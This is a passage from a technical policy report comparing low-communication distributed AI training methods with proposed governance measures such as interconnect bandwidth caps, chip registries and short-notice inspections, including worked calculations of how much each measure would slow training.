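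Covenant-72B is much larger than any of these. It used SparseLoCo with up to 20 replicas at a time, each on at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Anyone could join, and a validator checked whether samples of the submitted updates lowered the loss. Training on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing followed by 70 seconds of communication, so the chips computed 94.5 percent of the time.

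The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the link speeds in the paper, 110 Mbps for sending and 500 Mbps for receiving. Each replica had to receive updates from up to 19 others, about 37 GB in all, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbps. The numbers would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, eight times as fast. With the speeds as printed, the chips would have computed about 60 percent of the time and the run would have taken about 50 percent longer, which is still a modest delay for an operator determined to train.

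Nobody trained a copy of the 72-billion-weight model Covenant-72B in the ordinary way, so the effect of low-communication training on its quality is unknown. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored lower than Llama 2 on several other tests, and the two models were trained on different data.

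Google's experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo are smaller but have proper baselines. The largest by computation trained a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, using about a sixteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes another run, in which a 12-billion-weight model trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of training across eight data centers, the method required 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary training. The team also simulated training on 1.2 million chips, though its real experiments used only thousands. Despite constant failures, the simulated cluster spent 88 percent of its time on useful work with eight replicas, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training.

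The table below converts the older papers' results to differences in loss, so that they can be compared.

| Run | Weights | Replicas | H | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 500 | Loss 0.7% lower |
| OpenDiLoCo, 2024 | 1.1 billion | 4 | 125 | Loss 1.0% higher |
| OpenDiLoCo, 2024 | 1.1 billion | 4 | 500 | Loss 2.4% higher |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | Same loss |
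| Scaling laws, 2025 | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | Loss 1.1% higher |
| Scaling laws, 2025 | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | Loss 0.2% lower |
| Scaling laws, 2025 | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | Loss 0.3% higher |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | No matching run |

### Company networks and volunteer networks

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two settings that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one organization coordinates chips at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, independent contributors supply the chips and no central body coordinates them. No project has been fully decentralized, but Covenant-72B comes close, as does INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that the startup Prime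 Intellect trained in 2024 on up to 14 sites.

A company that links its own data centers may not need DiLoCo, because it can buy fast links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern US. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would carry 6 million Gbps between neighboring sites, enough for ordinary data parallelism with an exchange at every step. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. These examples show that distance is a weak obstacle, but they are poor evidence about interconnect caps, since a cap would forbid such links.

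Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training at frontier scale over the internet was probably feasible, but that volunteer projects were unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the capacity of a frontier data center. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could supply around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

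Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind when Lidin and colleagues published it, but it was still far smaller than frontier runs. By Epoch AI's figures, training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much. Frontier runs have probably grown since then. Epoch AI estimated that frontier runs had recently been growing fivefold a year and decentralized runs twentyfold. At those rates, decentralized runs would need five and a half years to catch up.

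A state or company with many pods under an interconnect cap would have slow links, like the volunteers, but it would own its chips, run them under one management and not need to recruit strangers. The thousandfold gap therefore mostly reflects how few chips the volunteers have, rather than the limit of what slow links allow. Kryś and colleagues similarly expect export controls to stay relevant, because low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need.

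### Many replicas and frontier size

Training on small pods requires many replicas, and the experiments provide the least evidence about training with many. Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight, and Covenant-72B used 20 but had no baseline for comparison. From the scaling-law data, Epoch AI estimates that a developer using eight replicas instead of one would need 1.5 times as much computation to reach the same loss. If every further eightfold increase in replicas multiplied the computation needed by another 1.5, then 100 replicas would need about 2.5 times as much as ordinary training and 10,000 would need about 6 times as much. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it goes far beyond the data. It could be too pessimistic, because the penalty shrank as models grew, or too optimistic, because nobody has trained a large model with hundreds of replicas. By Scher and Thiergart's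 standard, needing 2.5 times as much computation would probably not stop a state.

Synchronizing many replicas is also fragile. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, point out that the usual way of averaging updates waits for the slowest link and can abort if a single link fails. They replace part of the exact averaging with approximate averaging, in which each replica averages with one random partner at a time. A failed exchange makes the replicas differ a little more but doesn't stop the run. In tests on models of up to about a billion weights, the results were comparable to DiLoCo's or slightly worse.

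Model size is also a constraint because DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in every replica. At 16 bytes per weight, the training state of a trillion-weight model fills the memory of 200 H100s, not counting activations. The outer optimizer needs two more copies of the weights, although Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of that in the servers' ordinary memory. A pod of fewer than 200 H100s would have to move part of the training state into ordinary memory too, or split the model with other pods through pipeline parallelism, which sends activations across the slow links at every step. According to Epoch AI, the startup Pluralis has compressed those activations up to a hundredfold and trained an 8-billion-weight model this way. Larger models make this easier in one respect, because doubling a layer's width doubles the activations but quadruples the arithmetic, which gives the chips more time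 to send each byte.

Most leading models are also mixtures of experts, and there is less evidence about training these over slow connections. Decoupled DiLoCo matched ordinary training on two such models, the larger of which uses 3.8 billion weights per token.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, which takes a third as many FLOP as training on them. But it takes more chip time than the backward pass, because generation is limited by memory speed. Trainers also discard many attempts, because the grades give no basis for preferring one over another when the model gets every attempt at a problem right or every one wrong.

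Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, from 2025, was the largest decentralized experiment of this kind that Epoch AI knew of at the end of that year. More than 800 nodes generated attempts for a model with 32 billion weights, together using about four times as much computation as the nodes that trained it. The generating nodes didn't wait for the newest weights. Asynchronous schemes like this let the network deliver new weights while generation continues, and the attempts often come from a version of the model two to five updates old.

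Each node receives far more data than it sends. It sends back text, and a 10,000-token attempt is about 40 kilobytes, which takes a few thousandths of a second to send at 100 Mbps. It receives fresh weights, which total 64 GB for a 32-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. Without compression, downloading them at the same speed takes about 85 minutes.

INTELLECT-2 provides stronger evidence that the arrangement can run than that it produces a good model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though they say the cause may be reinforcement-learning methods generally rather than the slow network. The successor run, INTELLECT-3, was larger, but Prime Intellect trained it in a centralized cluster.

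For inference-only chips, the four-to-one ratio matters more than the final scores. Chips that can compute only the forward pass raise the capacity of unrestricted chips by at most half in pretraining, but they could do four-fifths of the work in a run divided like INTELLECT-2. Nvidia's H20 suits this work well because its memory is fast, even though its arithmetic is slow. A hard-wired chip such as Taalas's can't do the work because it can't load the new weights.

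The operator still needs a pretrained model and some chips that can run the backward pass. The training state for a model with 32 billion weights, not counting activations, fits on seven H100s, so a small unrestricted cluster could be enough to train on the output of a much larger restricted one. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing power in a future 10-gigawatt run would go to generating attempts and synthetic training data, work that is easier to spread over many sites than pretraining.

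## Calculations and tests of limits on groups of chips

Low-communication training has worked over links of about 100 Mbps. An interconnect cap would let chips inside a pod keep their fast links but limit the connection between pods to far less than that, with just enough bandwidth to carry users' text. Whether the cap can work depends on how much traffic training and inference each need, and on who controls the cables.

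### The Fixed Set

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, proposed a version called the Fixed Set in January 2024. Their working paper looked for features that could exempt a chip from US export controls, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. A similar idea would keep traffic outside an approved pod below 1 GB/s (8 Gbps). Ansari traces it to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Google trained its 12-billion-weight model across four regions using only 2 to 5 Gbps, so a cap at that level would no longer restrict training much.

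*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a Fixed Set would work. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each one to exchange data at full speed only with the others in the pod. A protected circuit certifies the connections, and the chips stop working if they detect altered firmware or an added chip. An alternative design gives every chip a cryptographic identity and a limit on its number of partner chips, which a regulator could later raise or lower.

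Both designs have practical problems. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so a pod has to accept replacements without letting its owner add extra chips, and nobody has settled how to do that securely. It is also unclear which component should enforce the limit. A network card or switch has information only about the devices plugged into it, while the software that manages a whole cluster may be easier to tamper with. One option is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and restrict who receives the keys.

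Limits on groups of chips may also be cheaper to tamper with than on-chip licences, because altering a few devices, instead of every chip, could be enough to carry averaged gradients between pods.

### A cap worked out for one model

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe putting the limit in the network equipment rather than in the chip. Each pod's outside connection would have a physical switch with a fast setting, such as 400 Gbps, and a slow one of 1 Mbps. Inspectors could check the setting in person or with cameras, without seeing any code, weights or users' data. This would work with chips already in use, but it would require access to the building.

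Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, on pods of 128 H100s. Meta used that many chips per replica for most of the pretraining. The calculation goes as follows:

- **Gradient:** 405 billion weights at 2 bytes each come to about 810 GB.
- **Time per step:** A pod processes 131,072 tokens per step, at 6 FLOP per weight per token. With each chip achieving 400 trillion FLOP per second, this takes 6.2 seconds.
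- **Training traffic:** 810 GB every 6.2 seconds is about 131 GB/s in each direction.
- **Inference traffic:** Sixteen H100s process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, so 128 would process 40,000. At 17 bits per token, enough to number every entry in the model's vocabulary, that is 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s).

Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference. To allow for low-communication training, Scher and Thiergart assume that pods send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. That leaves 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a cap of 1 Mbps (125 KB/s), which is about one and a half times what inference needs and about a hundredth of what low-communication training needs. At that rate, one exchange of updates would take 18 hours, and a 70-day run would take about 20 years.

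The slowdown depends heavily on the two assumed factors of a hundred. With Covenant-72B's settings (73-fold compression and an exchange every 30 steps), the cap would slow the Llama run about 480-fold. With hundredfold compression and the 500 steps between exchanges used in the first DiLoCo experiments, it would slow the run only about 21-fold, and the run would take four years. Nobody has combined those two settings on a large model. Scher and Thiergart also assume that a central server returns one compressed average to each pod. In Covenant-72B, every replica received all the others' updates separately, which would take much longer under the cap.

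The cap has a smaller margin against pipeline parallelism, which sends activations between pods. Scher and Thiergart consider a chain of 128 pods training a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with only 5,000 numbers per token passing from one pod to the next. The cap would let through 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, which they compare with 2.6 million for Llama. But the deeper model would need about 128 times as much arithmetic per token, so the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens per second even with fast links. The cap would therefore slow training of the deeper model about 1,600-fold without compression and 16-fold with it. Pluralis has reported compression of that order, though on a model with 8 billion weights. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a verification vendor's design brief, considers a looser cap of 1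 Gbps per 72-chip pod, combined with a router that sends requests to pods at random. It estimates a slowdown of at least 350-fold for a 60-trillion-weight model, but an AI research tool generated that figure and the design is untested.

A permanent 1 Mbps cap would also make a pod nearly unusable, because loading Llama would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. If data could flow both ways during those transfers, pods could exchange full updates about every 28,000 steps, though the longest interval in the experiments described above is 500 steps. Loading a model requires only incoming data, so the outgoing limit could stay in force even then.

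### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on real hardware in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project that Scher supervised. They used four A100s in two servers joined by a 100 Gbps link, and ran a program on each server to record its traffic.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of an 8-billion-weight model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
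| DiLoCo training of the same model, exchanging every 500 steps | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Text inference with a 70-billion-weight model | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |

The proposed limit is 1 MB/s, and all the inference work stayed within it once the model had loaded. DiLoCo reduced the training run's total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its spikes were still far above the limit and set off the alarm. If 1 MB/s were a hard cap, sending those 100 GB would take about 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the ordinary run took about an hour and a half with fast links.

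However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not compress the updates. Covenant-72B's method would shrink 100 GB to about 1.4 GB, which would take 23 minutes to send over a 1 MB/s link. The proposed limit would then barely slow this run, because only two chips share it. Per chip, it allows 512 times as much bandwidth as a 1 Mbps limit on a pod of 128 chips. To be useful, a cap has to account for how much computing power shares it.

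A cap as tight as Scher and Thiergart's would hinder inference involving images, though. The peak of 700 KB/s, from at most four chips, is more than five times what they would allow for a whole pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest setting the limit according to the kind of inference a cluster does.

Text inference has also become faster. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, Scher and Thiergart estimate up to 10,000 tokens per second per chip, or 1.4 MB/s for a 72-chip pod at two bytes per token. That is eleven times the cap derived from Llama. Their rough figures for training the same model come to about 13 MB/s after the same two reductions, each by a factor of a hundred. A cap that allowed this much inference would therefore slow low-communication training only about ninefold. Compressing the text could restore the margin, since they expect a token could take less than one bit.

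The prototype is also easy to cheat. Its monitoring program runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable." They cite a parallel prototype by Amodo that puts the limiter on separate network processors, which might be easier to secure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's program read the counters only every 15 seconds, which matters for an alarm but not for a hard cap. The small scale is a more serious limitation, since production clusters spread each model over many more chips and use them for experiments as well as serving customers.

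They do not settle whether a cap would stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or LoRA, which changes few weights. Under a 1 Mbps cap, sending a 10,000-token attempt at a problem out of the pod would take well under a second, while receiving new weights for a model the size of INTELLECT-2 would take six days. If the operator could load new weights every 48 hours, the pods could still generate attempts, but from an older version of the model than usual.

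### Training on small clusters over the internet

A cap on declared data centers doesn't limit chips elsewhere. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what a developer could train on clusters too small to require registration. The size threshold comes from a 2025 treaty proposal by Scher and others, which would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman assumes that each cluster has a 100 Mbps internet connection and that the run can last up to 740 days. At today's rate of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months would be outperformed by one started later with better chips and methods, so the 740-day limit assumes that a treaty has slowed progress considerably.

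Rahman's model reduces the arithmetic that the chips perform by two factors:

useful computation = FLOP performed × η × χ

The factor η covers losses from spreading out the training run. Exchanging updates infrequently causes a loss of 2 to 10 percent, and compressing them causes a loss of about 1 percent. Averaging replicas that have learned from different text causes a much larger loss of 10 to 85 percent. If a model spans several clusters, compressing its activations causes a further loss.

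The factor χ is a penalty for training a model on too much or too little text for its size. The Chinchilla rule gives the best combination of model size and amount of text for a given amount of computation. Small clusters have too little memory for a large model, so a developer using them for a big run ends up training a small model on far too much text. The targets below are amounts of computation after applying η but before applying χ.

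| Target (FLOP) | Clusters | Hardware cost | η | χ | Value after both penalties (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last target is the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Reaching it would take about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the resulting model would only be as good as one from a well-balanced run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data center. The 180-billion-weight model would have to process about 235 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Rahman acknowledges that the largest runs would need more text than anyone has assembled from the open web, and the calculation doesn't account for repeated text being less useful for training.

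The table doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models." A value of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP equals Rahman's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and is about a twenty-fourth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Rahman argues that χ penalizes moderately overtrained models too heavily, since developers often prefer them because they are cheaper to run. But the largest run uses 51 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and even without χ it would reach only a fifth of Grok 4's computation. A developer using 2026 methods would get a better model than GPT-4 from the same computation, but frontier developers would benefit from those methods too.

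The narrower claim, that a developer could cross legal thresholds this way, is much stronger. Legal thresholds are based on the number of operations performed, not the quality of the model, so neither penalty keeps a run below them. The first run needs two replicas, well within what researchers have tested, but the second needs 34. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion weights, while the $3.8 billion run would have 2,353 replicas, each spread over two clusters. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty about runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman's model at least assumes a larger penalty than Epoch AI's extrapolation does. For 34 replicas, Rahman's η implies 2.7 times the computation of ordinary training, while Epoch AI's extrapolation implies about twice.

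### Loose links and tight caps

Scher and Thiergart regard bandwidth limits as promising, while Rahman advises against them, but they consider very different speeds. Rahman's 100 Mbps for 16 chips is 6.25 Mbps per chip. A cap of 1 Mbps for 128 chips is about 0.008 Mbps per chip, which is 800 times tighter.

Rahman's own figures show what happens as the links get slower. These are the cheapest ways the model found to reach 10²⁵ FLOP:

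| Connection per cluster | Clusters | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Cutting bandwidth from 100 to 10 Mbps raises the cost about 90-fold. The network at 10 Mbps has about 90 times as many chips and does slightly less arithmetic, so its chips would spend around 99 percent of their time waiting. Even 10 Mbps for 16 chips allows 80 times as much bandwidth per chip as Scher and Thiergart's cap. The size of the jump may partly reflect the settings available in the model, since Rahman also writes that DiLoCo remains workable at lower speeds with more compression and longer intervals. Still, both this result and the calculation for Llama indicate that a tight enough cap makes training very expensive.

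Rahman objects that a limit on internet speeds would be hard to enforce, because a fast connection costs almost nothing compared with a cluster of AI chips and there are too many broadband customers to audit. Holding all of them far below present speeds would be an extreme measure. In a declared data center, by contrast, inspectors can look at the cables and install the switches. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the supply of network equipment. Because a 5G phone connection is about 500 times as fast as the cap, they suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. A government that left the agreement could switch the fast links back on.

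### Measures for chips outside declared data centers

For unregistered clusters, Rahman recommends measures that track chips and people instead of data. The table compares them with bandwidth caps, which Rahman advises against:

| Measure | Effect on non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
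| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A registry would record who owns each chip and every transfer. This suits the problem because a distributed run is less efficient than an ordinary one and so needs more chips. A server at a known place could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which cannot travel faster than light. Many chips already in use lack the firmware for this, and this gap in coverage will last as long as those chips remain useful.

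Existing proposals use only computing speed to decide which clusters must register, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster below the limit can hold a larger model. Rahman would also require any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to register. By Rahman's estimate, this memory threshold would cut the largest model an unregistered cluster could hold from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half, which a state could easily pay. The developer would also need about five times as many clusters for a model of the same quality, and so more staff and more purchases for others to notice. The threshold would not affect the $3.8 billion run, because its clusters of 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 GB each.

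Whistleblower programs depend on those extra staff. Rahman models them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such programs among six largely independent ways to check compliance, along with interviews and intelligence work. These need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Rahman rates whistleblowing as weak against states because a program run by one government can't easily reach people working for another.

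Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia agreed to allow up to 18 inspections a year of each other's facilities. They are useful against a distributed run because inspectors can use evidence from one site to find the others. With some newer methods, training can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.
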